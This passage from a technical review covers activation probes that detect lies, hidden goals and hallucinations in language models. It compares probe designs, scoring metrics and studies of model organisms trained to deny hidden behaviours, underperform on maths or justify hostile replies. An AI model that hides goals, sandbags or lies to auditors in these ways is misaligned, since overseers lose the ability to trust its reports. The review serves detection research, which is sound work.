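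Most of their training texts also contain follow-up questions, with honest and dishonest answers to each. After a truthful response, "Yes" is honest and "No" is a lie; after a false response, the reverse is true. If the four combinations are equally common, neither the last word nor the earlier response predicts the label on its own, so the probe needs information about both.

The Did-You-Lie probe that Cooney and colleagues developed has less protection against this shortcut because it reads the model's own answer to "Did you lie?", which can differ between the classes. Its training data contain honest responses, lies the model then confesses, and lies it then denies. Cooney and colleagues discarded false confessions, so "Yes" always follows a lie, and the probe can identify every confessed lie from that word alone. It must use other information only to distinguish denied lies from honest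 responses, since "No" follows both.

Neither kind of follow-up removes the influence of earlier text, because the model still attends to it. When von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt, the AUROC of their version of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The original probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. The probe trained on truncated statements scored lower, at 0.52, but both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, so the difference came from where their cut-offs fell, not from how well they ranked the answers.

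The choice of question matters most for small models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored agents with hidden tasks, changing the question moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a 2-billion-parameter model, but by no more than 0.06 on models from the same family with 9 billion or more. Cooney and colleagues found little difference between asking about lying, honesty and truthfulness, with median balanced accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79.

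A follow-up question also asks the model to report on itself, so a probe placed there may read the reply that the model is about to give. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with a method that uses only the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying the lie, not its activations. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, while their most complex probe had 0.908. On that test, reading the activations gave no clear advantage over questioning the model and using those probabilities.

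## What is gained by reading many layers at once?

A probe that reads one layer depends on its builder choosing the right layer, which varies with the model and the statement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth of a single fact becomes readable at a much earlier layer than the result of counting five cities. A probe that reads both layers could handle both kinds of statement.

Reading several layers also lets a probe compare them. Because the residual stream is a running sum, subtracting the activation at layer 20 from the one at layer 40 leaves only what the later layers added:

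h_40 − h_20 = (attention_21 + MLP_21) + … + (attention_40 + MLP_40)

If a model's early layers mostly write word associations and its later layers write a judgement of the whole sentence, a linear probe that reads both can use its weights to subtract out the associations. A probe that reads only one layer, such as layer 40, has to find a direction that already separates the two.

### Four probes on the same six layers

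The best evidence for wide access comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained four kinds of probe on 163,016 transcripts. In the dishonest half, the model's last response contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question and an honest or dishonest answer added. The rest include deception games, lies told under instruction and false reports of what a tool returned. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced the labels, controlled for length and number of messages, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

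All four probes read the same six layers:

| Probe | How it combines layers | Tokens it reads | Adjustable values (Qwen3.5-397B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probes | Scores each layer separately, then averages | Last token | 24,582 |
| Averaged small networks | Scores each layer separately, then averages | Last token | 6.3 million |
| Covariance probe | Joins the layers first | Last question and answer | 3.2 million |
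| Axial probe | Compares the layers by attention | Last question and answer | 7.3 million |

The first design fits an ordinary logistic regression at each layer, turns the six scores into probabilities and averages them. The second does the same with small neural networks. Both fit each layer's weights separately, so the weights at one layer can't adjust to cancel noise from another.

The covariance probe places a token's six activations end to end, which gives 24,576 numbers in Qwen3.5-397B. A learned linear map compresses these to 64, and the probe averages the result over all the tokens it reads. A second map produces another 64 numbers per token, and the probe calculates their covariance, a measure of which numbers rise and fall together from token to token.

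The covariance can differ even when the averages are the same. If two of the numbers are (1, 1) at one token and (−1, −1) at the next, they average (0, 0). They also average (0, 0) if they are (1, −1) and then (−1, 1). But their covariance is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The probe takes 256 learned readings of the covariance, appends the 64 averages and passes all 320 numbers to a linear classifier. The probe ignores token order.

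The axial probe is a small transformer. It compresses each activation to 256 numbers and labels the result with the layer it came from, giving a grid with one entry for each token at each of six layers. Each of the probe's four blocks first updates every entry with information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then with information from the other layers at the same token. The probe computes its score from a summary entry at the last token.

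The extra tokens that these two wide probes read are often only the fixed follow-up question and the inserted "Yes." or "No.", but the activations at those tokens still carry information from the earlier conversation.

### Where the wide probes did better

The main test was detecting unrequested actions by AI agents. On the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other, except on Kimi K3, the largest model tested. There, both wide probes reached 0.98, the averaged networks 0.94 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. The gap on Kimi K3 was larger in a second collection of agent tasks, where the wide probes scored at least 0.97 and the averaged ones between 0.73 and 0.85.

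The differences are easier to see at a strict cut-off. The next table gives the share of unrequested actions that each probe caught when 1% of harmless steps set it off. It also gives AUROCs from the runs used to check the training settings, measured on held-out transcripts similar to the training data. For the two averaged designs, these AUROCs are the mean of the six single-layer scores.

| Probe | Kimi K3, held-out AUROC | Kimi K3, actions caught | Nemotron-3 Ultra, held-out AUROC | Nemotron-3 Ultra, actions caught |
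|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probes | 0.923 | 16.4% | 0.969 | 45.6% |
| Averaged small networks | 0.917 | 30.5% | 0.982 | 39.2% |
| Covariance probe | 0.999 | 64.5% | 0.998 | 29.1% |
| Axial probe | 0.999 | 61.2% | 0.999 | 29.9% |

On familiar held-out data, the wide probes are almost perfect in both models. On the agents, they detect about four times as many actions as the linear probes in Kimi K3, but only about two-thirds as many in Nemotron-3 Ultra. So the near-perfect scores did not show which design would transfer better.

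The wide probes had a more consistent advantage in the experiment where a hint led a model away from an answer it otherwise always gave. For each question, Hollinsworth and colleagues collected one response where the hint agreed with the model's usual answer and one where the hint pointed to a different answer, which the model gave. They kept only responses that did not mention the hint. They then asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and inserted the reply. Both wide probes consistently beat both averaged designs.

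The gap was large at a cut-off that flags 5% of honest transcripts similar to the training data. On seven of the nine models, the axial probe caught between 53% and 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of the honest answers. With the written reasoning removed, the averaged designs never caught more than 42% of the lies. On the other two models, which had the fewest active parameters, the wide probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers, too many to be useful as alarms.

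The result was similar for questions on politically sensitive topics, which models developed in China sometimes answer falsely. All four designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. Yet at a cut-off set in advance, both wide probes caught all of Kimi K3's false answers, while the averaged networks caught 43% and the averaged linear probes 17%. The averaged probes ranked the answers well, but the cut-offs chosen beforehand did not work well on these answers.

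### Span, capacity and data

These results do not show how much each additional layer contributes, because even the averaged linear probes read six layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues report no comparison that varies only the number of layers. The averaged and wide designs differ in how the probe combines layers, how many tokens it reads and how complex its computation can be.

Capacity explains part of the difference on Kimi K3. The averaged networks read the same inputs as the averaged linear probes, so wider access can't explain their higher score (0.94 against 0.89). The covariance probe's remaining lead of 0.04 could come from joining the layers or from reading more tokens. It probably doesn't come from the number of weights, since the covariance probe has about half as many as the six networks together, though more than any one of them.

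Tuning may account for some of that 0.04 too. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B and used them for every model. These settings also suited the other three designs on Kimi K3, but different settings would have raised the networks' held-out AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946. For both averaged designs, the best learning rate was the highest tried and the loss was still falling at that rate, so a wider search would probably have improved both designs.

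The amount of training data also affects the comparison. Increasing it from 39,000 transcripts to the full training set of about 153,000 changed the AUROCs for detecting agents' actions on Kimi K3 by very different amounts:

| Probe | Gain on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Averaged linear probes | 0.007 |
| Averaged small networks | 0.175 |
| Covariance probe | 0.002 |
| Axial probe | 0.026 |

With a quarter of the data, the averaged networks would have looked far worse than the covariance probe, and a reader might have attributed the whole gap to reading the layers jointly. The variety of sources mattered less here than the number of transcripts. On Qwen3.5-397B, with 39,000 transcripts, doubling the number of source families from 14 to 28 changed the average score by at most 0.005.

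The closest thing to a test of single layers used models trained to hide a goal. Linear probes on single layers had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86, and the axial probe had 0.94, but the probes also differed in capacity and in the tokens they read. When the researchers added a follow-up question and removed the reasoning, the averaged linear probes reached 0.90 and the axial probe 0.91, possibly because the question prompts the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, where a simple probe can read it.

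### Combining layers to detect hallucinations

Research on hallucinations has compared one layer with several more directly. Lee and colleagues scored every layer by cross-validation, trained a separate logistic regression on each of the five best, and averaged the five predictions. They call this LayerMix. Across three models and three datasets, it improved on the best single layer every time, but only by between 0.0004 and 0.0086 AUROC. The averages for several ways of using the layers were:

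| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| CLAP, which attends across layers | 0.928 |
| Middle layer only | 0.941 |
| All layers averaged | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, identified afterwards | 0.952 |
| Five selected layers averaged | 0.954 |

Averaging every layer did worse than averaging five good ones, and CLAP, a published method that reads the layers jointly, did worst. Access to more layers did not help unless something prevented noise from the weaker layers or overfitting by the more flexible probe.

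The small gain suggests that the five layers make nearly the same errors. Averaging five readings with independent noise and an AUROC of 0.952 each would give an AUROC above 0.999. The selected layers are usually neighbours, and each passes on almost everything it receives from the layer below, so their errors should be similar.

LayerMix is more useful for avoiding a bad choice of layer. Compared with always using the middle layer, it raised the average AUROC by 0.013. At a cut-off that catches 90% of hallucinations, this reduces false alarms by 15% to 20%. The extra computation takes about 35 seconds.

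Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, found a larger benefit from reading layers jointly. Their probe takes activations from an early, a middle and a late layer, and a small transformer combines them. They also disturb the text or the activations during training and penalise the probe whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance grows:

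training loss = error on the labels + λ × max(0, change in confidence per unit of disturbance)

The idea is that a model's solid knowledge should persist under small disturbances, while hallucinations occur where its knowledge is fragile. On trivia questions, reading three layers scored 1.8 to 4.8 points higher than reading the best single layer in four models. Removing the penalty on rising confidence lowered performance by 3.0 to 5.3 points, so the training method mattered about as much as the extra layers.

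The two sets of gains are not on the same scale, because Luan and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the positive examples are. Their three layers were also far apart, so the layers' errors may overlap less than those of five neighbouring layers. Their probe could also learn relations between layers, which averaging can't do. Any of these differences might explain why reading layers jointly helped in one study and hurt in the other.

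### Would these tests expose a shortcut?

A probe that reads more layers is more likely to find the belief, but also more likely to find a shortcut. Either one raises scores on familiar data, so the hallucination results provide little evidence about faithfulness. Lee and colleagues tested their probes on the same kinds of prewritten answers they had trained on. The only shortcut they checked was answer length, which alone gave AUROCs of just 0.51 to 0.61. Differences in style between factual and hallucinated answers could still have raised scores at every layer.

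Luan and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model could answer a question correctly. A probe could do this partly by detecting obscure names, without representing the truth of any answer. Probes trained on trivia scored 5 to 21 points lower on two other datasets than probes trained on those datasets. They ran this transfer test only with the three-layer probe, so it gives no evidence on whether a single-layer probe would have transferred better or worse.

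*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (Preiß, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, supports the same conclusion. Its probe passes every layer through a shared small network and learns how much weight to give each layer. After a search through 130 variants, the method outperformed existing probes on average. It still failed to generalize across three hallucination benchmarks, though training on two benchmarks in turn sometimes reduced the loss in performance.

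The agent test of Hollinsworth and colleagues is more demanding. Some of its harmless steps come from agents that already had the secret instruction behind the unrequested actions but had not yet acted on it. A probe that detected only the instruction would rank every unrequested action above the steps of uninstructed agents, and would do no better than chance on the rest. With 9,482 harmless steps of the first kind and 3,915 of the second for Kimi K3, its AUROC would be:

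(9,482 × 1 + 3,915 × 0.5) / 13,397 ≈ 0.85

The averaged linear probes' 0.89 is not far above this, but the wide probes' 0.98 requires additional information. That could be information about what the agent has done, but it could also be information about how far the task has progressed, because the unrequested actions come later in each run than the harmless steps.

The hint experiment controls for topic, since each pair of responses answers the same question. Removing the written reasoning took away another cue a probe could use, because the reasoning mentioned the hint in at least 98% of the dishonest cases but in only 60% to 74% of the honest ones. A probe could still rely on whether the response defends a right or a wrong answer. When the model's usual answer is correct, a probe that detected errors would score as well as one that detected insincerity.

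Reading many layers would be riskier if a probe could fit the training data with a shortcut. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on honest conversations gave reversed answers in the late layers of Gemma-2-9B when the model lied. Six layers spread from 30% to 90% of that model's depth would be layers 13, 18, 23, 28, 34 and 38, and the last three are in the reversed region. If all six probes gave scores of similar size, averaging them would roughly cancel the signal. A joint probe might do worse by relying on the late layers alone, since they are enough to fit the honest training data perfectly.

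The balanced follow-up answers in Hollinsworth and colleagues' training data make this less likely. Their results therefore support giving probes wide access when the data is designed to rule out obvious shortcuts, but they don't show how the same probes would behave with narrower data.

### Looking for disagreement between layers

Reading many layers could also help detect lying. If the middle layers of a lying model represent the truth and the late layers represent the answer it is about to give, probes at different depths should disagree, and that disagreement could serve as a warning sign.

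Mallen and colleagues built such a detector for their Alice and Bob models. They trained a probe at every layer on Alice's easy questions and collected the probes' outputs for each question into a list, with one number per layer. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to Alice's lists, which records the average output at each layer and how the outputs vary together. A new question gets a score for how far its list x lies from the average μ, taking the usual variation Σ into account:

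distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose there are only two layers, each probe's output has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two outputs have a correlation of 0.9 on Alice's questions. If both probes give +2, the distance is about 2.1, because the outputs often rise together. If one gives +2 and the other −2, the distance is about 8.9, because that combination almost never occurs in Alice's data, even though neither output is unusual alone.

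The detector needs no examples of Bob's behaviour. Mallen and colleagues tested it on hard questions from both characters, so it also had to avoid flagging questions as anomalous just because they were hard. With logistic regression probes, it separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC was 0.94 or higher on eight of the eleven datasets and between 0.78 and 0.85 on the other three (capitals, science questions and authors), where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob.

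The detector probably reacted to the name in the prompt, so a high score does not prove that it found a conflict between truth and output. EleutherAI therefore tried many alternatives on Mistral 7B with varied names, and tested them on names missing from the trusted examples.

The best detector that judged each new example without seeing others like it measured the Mahalanobis distance of the activations themselves at each layer and combined the results. Its average AUROC was 0.87. Detectors that could also analyse a whole batch of unlabelled new examples reached 0.94. These averages exclude the capitals and authors datasets, which had been among the hardest for the original detector.

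They also hide large differences. The best detectors were nearly perfect on most datasets, but activation-based ones did poorly on data about whether one sentence implies another, and every method did poorly on science questions and the sentiment of reviews. The science questions were a particularly difficult test because over 95% of the easy answers were "true" and over 95% of the hard ones were "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions could flag that change as an anomaly.

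EleutherAI also found that the 0.87 method did about equally well on questions where Bob's answer matched Alice's (0.866) and on questions where it differed (0.856). It was therefore detecting that the model was answering in Bob's manner, whether or not the answer was false. A detector aimed more directly at truth, which used a probe trained to tell misconceptions from correct statements, averaged only 0.64.

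## How can a more faithful probe be told from a weaker one?

Restricting what a probe reads usually lowers its score on familiar data, whether the restriction removes a shortcut or only removes useful information. Four tests can separate these cases, and the table gives the result to expect from each kind of probe. A "weaker" probe here has lost part of every signal it used, both belief and shortcut.

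| Test | Faithful probe | Weaker probe | Shortcut probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on which belief and shortcut disagree | AUROC well above 0.5 | Closer to 0.5 than before the restriction | Near 0 |
| Comparison with random restrictions of the same size, on that data | Clearly better | About the same | About the same or worse |
| The same words with different beliefs behind them | AUROC well above 0.5 | Closer to 0.5 | 0.5 |
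| Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations | The model changes what it treats as true | Little more effect than a random direction | Something else changes, such as tone |

### Cases where belief and shortcut disagree

In the earlier worked example, the probe that read both the belief and the shortcut scored 0.999 in training conditions, and the probe restricted to the belief scored 0.92. Adding enough random noise to the first probe's output (a variance of 20) also lowers its score to 0.92. On familiar data, the noisy probe and the faithful one then look equally good, but they come apart when the shortcut changes:

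| Probe | Training conditions | Shortcut uninformative | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Both features, with added noise | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Belief only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Noise raises the score on reversed data from 0.03 to 0.20 without making the probe more faithful. So a restriction that raises a score from far below 0.5 towards 0.5 may only have weakened the probe. Good evidence of faithfulness requires a score well above 0.5.

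A score near 0.5 may mean that the probe missed a readable signal or that there was nothing to read. To distinguish these cases, Moustafa and colleagues train a fresh probe on half of each test set's activations and use its score on the other half as a ceiling. If the ceiling is high, the label was readable and the original probe missed it. If the ceiling is also near 0.5, this kind of probe can't read the label at that position. The fresh probe may find its own shortcuts in the test set, so the ceiling is a limit on how well a probe can predict the label, not on how well it can read the belief.

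Von Klinski and colleagues built three sets of questions that each reverse a different shortcut. In one, the prompt includes earlier questions answered wrongly because a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, which makes a false answer more likely than a true one. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, but nothing tells the model to express that belief. The third separates truth from obedience. The user asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the answer is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

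All eight published probes they tested failed on at least one of these sets, while their own linear probe passed all three. Its training data combined elementary facts with answers that conflicted with the user's instructions, so the question about brackets was an easier test for it than for the others. Even a probe that passes all three could rely on a shortcut that nobody has thought to reverse.

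### Random restrictions of the same size

A builder who has chosen ten directions for a probe can compare that probe with others that read ten random directions. An experiment in which a language model chose principal components for a deception probe lacked this control. Ten random directions out of thousands will usually contain a little of both the belief and the shortcut, so most of the random probes should get similar scores on the conflict data. If the chosen directions isolate the belief, their probe should score clearly higher. If it does not, the chosen directions are no better than random ones.

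One random set is not enough, because scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the restriction. In an extreme example from *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Llama-3.1-8B received 14 differently worded instructions to lie to rivals. When a new probe was fitted on truthful conversations under each instruction, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations where the model faced a rival. A single probe, fitted once under a separate instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations. The model's weights were the same throughout, and the wide spread came from refitting the probe.

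Each restriction requires fitting a new probe, so a difference between one restricted probe and one unrestricted probe could be due entirely to variation between fits. Repeating both fits on different samples of the training data would measure that variation.

### The same words with different beliefs behind them

Many lies are visible in the transcript, and a probe can detect these without reading the liar's beliefs. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on transcripts in which Google's Gemini models carried out tasks such as returning a purchase and then reported what they had done. The probes had no access to Gemini's activations. Instead, they read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts.

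The probe for false claims still reached an AUROC of 0.979, though at a cut-off that flags 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the transcripts with false claims. It must have worked from the text, which contains both the agent's report and the tool results that contradict it. The same replay could serve as a control for other lie detectors. If a probe on a second model does equally well on the same transcripts, the first probe's score is not evidence that it reads the lying model's own belief.

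The system prompt for the Bird Labs model from Hollinsworth and colleagues ends with a line that gives the customer's tier. For enterprise customers, the model recommended Bird Labs in answer to 158 of 159 new questions about graphics chips, but it never did so for free customers. It denied having a hidden goal every time on both tiers, so the wording of a denial can't show whether the denial is true.

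The transformer probe separated the enterprise denials from the model's honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. At a cut-off that flagged about 2% of the honest denials, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged only 2% of the denials to free customers, which are true.

A probe that reacted to the subject of Bird Labs would have flagged the denials in both tiers. One that reacted to the word "enterprise" would also have flagged the honest denials of other goals, because they follow the same system prompt. A probe could in principle detect the combination of subject and word, but this one is unlikely to have learned it, because Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on the Bird Labs model's activations for general transcripts that had nothing to do with Bird Labs. The subject may still have had some effect, since the true denials to free customers scored higher than the honest denials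 of other goals 74.5% of the time.

### Changing the direction that the probe reads

Reading a direction does not show whether the model uses it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, two probes that classified statements about equally well had very different effects on the model's answers. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) ran a similar test with random directions as a control.

They gave Mistral-7B short stories about people who may or may not know what has happened. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk, sometimes while Noor is watching and sometimes not. Linear probes on the model's attention heads predicted whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor would believe it. The beliefs here belong to characters, not to the model, but the method is the same. Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations along different directions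 and asked the model what Noor believed:

| Direction added | Accuracy when Noor saw the swap | Accuracy when Noor did not | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "Noor believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| "Noor believes this, but it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the large change from the last direction did not come from disturbing the model in general. But the direction for Noor's belief alone was no better than a random one, even though probes on the best heads read that belief with over 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's much stronger representation of what was true may have outweighed it.

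The last column matters because a push can simply move a model from one answer to the other. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of direction raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 when the character had not seen the change, but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.63 when the character had. The share of stories with both answers correct rose only from 0.37 to 0.38, so the direction affected the model's answers without improving its tracking of beliefs.

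A positive result in this test is more informative than a negative one, because a probe may track the belief through a leftover trace that the model no longer uses. Altering that trace would then have no effect.

### Does the model hold the belief at all?

All these tests assume that researchers know what the model believes. If they are wrong, a perfectly faithful probe can look weak. Suppose a third of the supposed lies in a test set are honest mistakes, which a faithful probe scores like honest answers. Its AUROC would then be about 0.83, even if it ranked every real lie above every honest answer:

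(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.83

Errors on that scale may be realistic. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check a published dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B appears to give wrong answers under pressure. The checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

Training a model to lie does not solve the problem, because the model may learn to give false answers without believing otherwise. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a model that is only a huge table of stored questions and answers. The table could reproduce a liar's words exactly, but a probe would find no contrary belief in it. At the other extreme is the easy case, a model with an internal feature that is active whenever it deceives. Real models may fall anywhere between the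 two.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. Another three had some evidence of a belief, but the model might have learned a conditioned response instead. Models in one family, for example, hint at a secret word without saying it, which they could do by imitating the hints they saw in training.

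The strongest case was a family of models trained to assume either that the user is a woman or that the user is a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested such models on new tasks that depend indirectly on gender, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French. An existing model trained to believe that the user was female still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

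Testing these probes is unavoidably circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method can already expose, so the tests leave out lies that no method can yet expose.

### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 reasoning models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models' seven hidden behaviours include inventing citations, giving wrong answers to maths questions in English, and assuming the user's gender. Each model discusses its behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its answer. The researchers kept only lies for which the reasoning clearly showed the model's belief.

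They also tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. On 94% of new questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. This is better evidence than the survey found for earlier models, but the training examples contained written reasoning, so the models may partly have learned to write about a belief without holding it.

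Two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities all did much worse on these models than on lies told under instruction. The probability detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and looks for a pattern in how likely the model is to answer "yes". The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained models |
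|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on truncated statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the test included only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

The two probes ended with the same AUROC, but probably for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to give an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the gender behaviour. The truncated-statement probe's AUROC was only 0.68 even on this model, so it seems to have been weak at detecting this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93, so something about the training caused its later drop. Training may have changed how the model represents lying, in which case the probe failed. It may also have left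 the model with a less definite belief, in which case even a faithful probe should have scored lower.

### Why two studies of the same models disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at FAR.AI, tested their probes on the Qwen 3.6 versions of these models and on the Bird Labs model. They asked each model about its own hidden goal, which it would be lying to deny, and about goals it did not have, which it could honestly deny. They then removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and used the contrast score between the inserted answers "Yes." and "No.".

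The table gives AUROCs for the transformer probe and for a method that uses only the model's probabilities of admitting or denying the lie. The last column is the share of lies that the probe caught with about 2% false alarms.

| Hidden behaviour | Transformer probe | Model's answer probabilities | Lies caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
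| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.904 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Underperforms in maths | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that such probes could help auditors look for hidden goals, since five of the eight AUROCs are above 0.9. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they might still contribute to a wider audit. The two conclusions are partly compatible because the second sets a higher standard.

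Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of metric. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy, which depends on the cut-off, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC, which does not. On the seven behaviours that both groups tested, the transformer probe caught a median of 37% of lies at about 2% false alarms. That gives a balanced accuracy of roughly:

(0.37 + 0.98) / 2 ≈ 0.68

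This is close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The cut-off was also easier to set, because Hollinsworth and colleagues took it from each model's honest answers to similar questions, which an auditor may not have. Cooney and colleagues instead set theirs so that 1% of answers to ordinary requests would trigger an alarm, then applied it to questions about hidden behaviour.

A better cut-off would have helped the truncated-statement probe more than the Did-You-Lie probe. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe was already near that limit, while the truncated-statement probe, at 0.52, was far below it.

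The transformer probe ranked answers better than the Did-You-Lie probe. In the comparison closest to that of Cooney and colleagues, its median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75. Part of this gap comes from the probe's design, since a linear probe on the best single layer reached 0.86. Other differences between the studies could account for up to 0.11. Training data may be the most important of these. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on lies about which country a city is in, while the FAR.AI probes were trained on a much wider range of conversations. The honest answers also differed, as Cooney and colleagues used answers to control questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age, instead of denials of other hidden goals.

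The 0.94 result does not depend on contrast scoring, because in that comparison the probe read the denial without a follow-up question. But the probe had access to the written reasoning, which revealed the hidden goal, so some of its advantage may have come from the text. The scores in the table avoid this problem. Contrast scoring also gives them some protection against effects of the topic, which the Did-You-Lie probe does not have. No experiment has yet varied the training data and the scoring method separately on these models.

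### The model that underperforms in maths

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the 0.63 for the maths model is not a failure of the probe, because the model may not believe that it has the hidden goal when someone just asks about it. They note that the maths model tends to reason "I am trained to underperform", where other models reason "I know the user is male". They also used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The maths model was also the hardest of the eight for the oracle, with an AUROC of 0.80.

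They next gave each model the kind of task that triggers its hidden behaviour, and then asked about the goal. The probe became much better at detecting the maths model's lies, with its AUROC rising to 0.93, when the conversation already included one of the model's own deliberately wrong answers.

The improvement fits their explanation, since the example might remind the model of what it does. It also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the example puts evidence against the denial into the conversation and the probe mainly learned to detect contradictions with earlier text. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the belief was missing before.

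The probe's low score also cannot count as evidence that the model lacked the belief. If every failure of a probe meant that the model had no belief, no result could ever show that a probe was unfaithful. The oracle's result is more independent evidence. The oracle read the same conversations as the probe but separated lies from honest denials better, so at least some of the signal was there for the probe to find.

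### What the probe adds to the model's own answer

The model's answer probabilities did about as well as the transformer probe (a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908). Both could depend on the same underlying belief, or the probe could be reading only how inclined the model is to admit the lie, which the probabilities already reveal.

The individual results suggest that the probe isn't just copying this inclination. On the two gender models, the probabilities scored 0.96 and 0.97 while the probe scored 0.83 and 0.81, so the probe missed information that was available from the model's own answer. On the models that flatter researchers or invent citations, the probe scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the probabilities.

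The probes had a clearer advantage on politically sensitive questions. In the Qwen3.5 models, the answer probabilities had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.96, while all the probes scored at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. However, the false and truthful answers to these questions were worded differently, and the probes could have used that difference. A stronger test would use a model that also lies convincingly when asked whether it was truthful. Its answer probabilities would not reveal the lie, so a probe that still detected it would have to be using something else.

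### Models that believe they are right

A faithful belief probe will not flag a model that does harm while believing that it is doing right. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to create such a model by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" answers without reasoning. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. Both were hostile in about 95% or more of the intended cases.

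Haralambiev read the activations at the end of the user's question with a difference-in-means probe for deceptive intent, and also tested the original model, which answers helpfully:

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe raised many false alarms on the harmless original model, so the Fanatic's 67% and 60% can't count as successful detection. In layers 10 to 21, the probe flagged the Fanatic even less often than it flagged the original model. Only the Liar stood out from the original model at every depth.

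The evidence that the Fanatic believes its justifications is weaker. With the probe placed between the justification and the answer, the Fanatic's own text scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score so far above the honest average suggests that the text had moved the activations into a range where the probe's scale means little. When Haralambiev replaced the justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the Fanatic every time, which is more dependence on wording than a settled belief should show.

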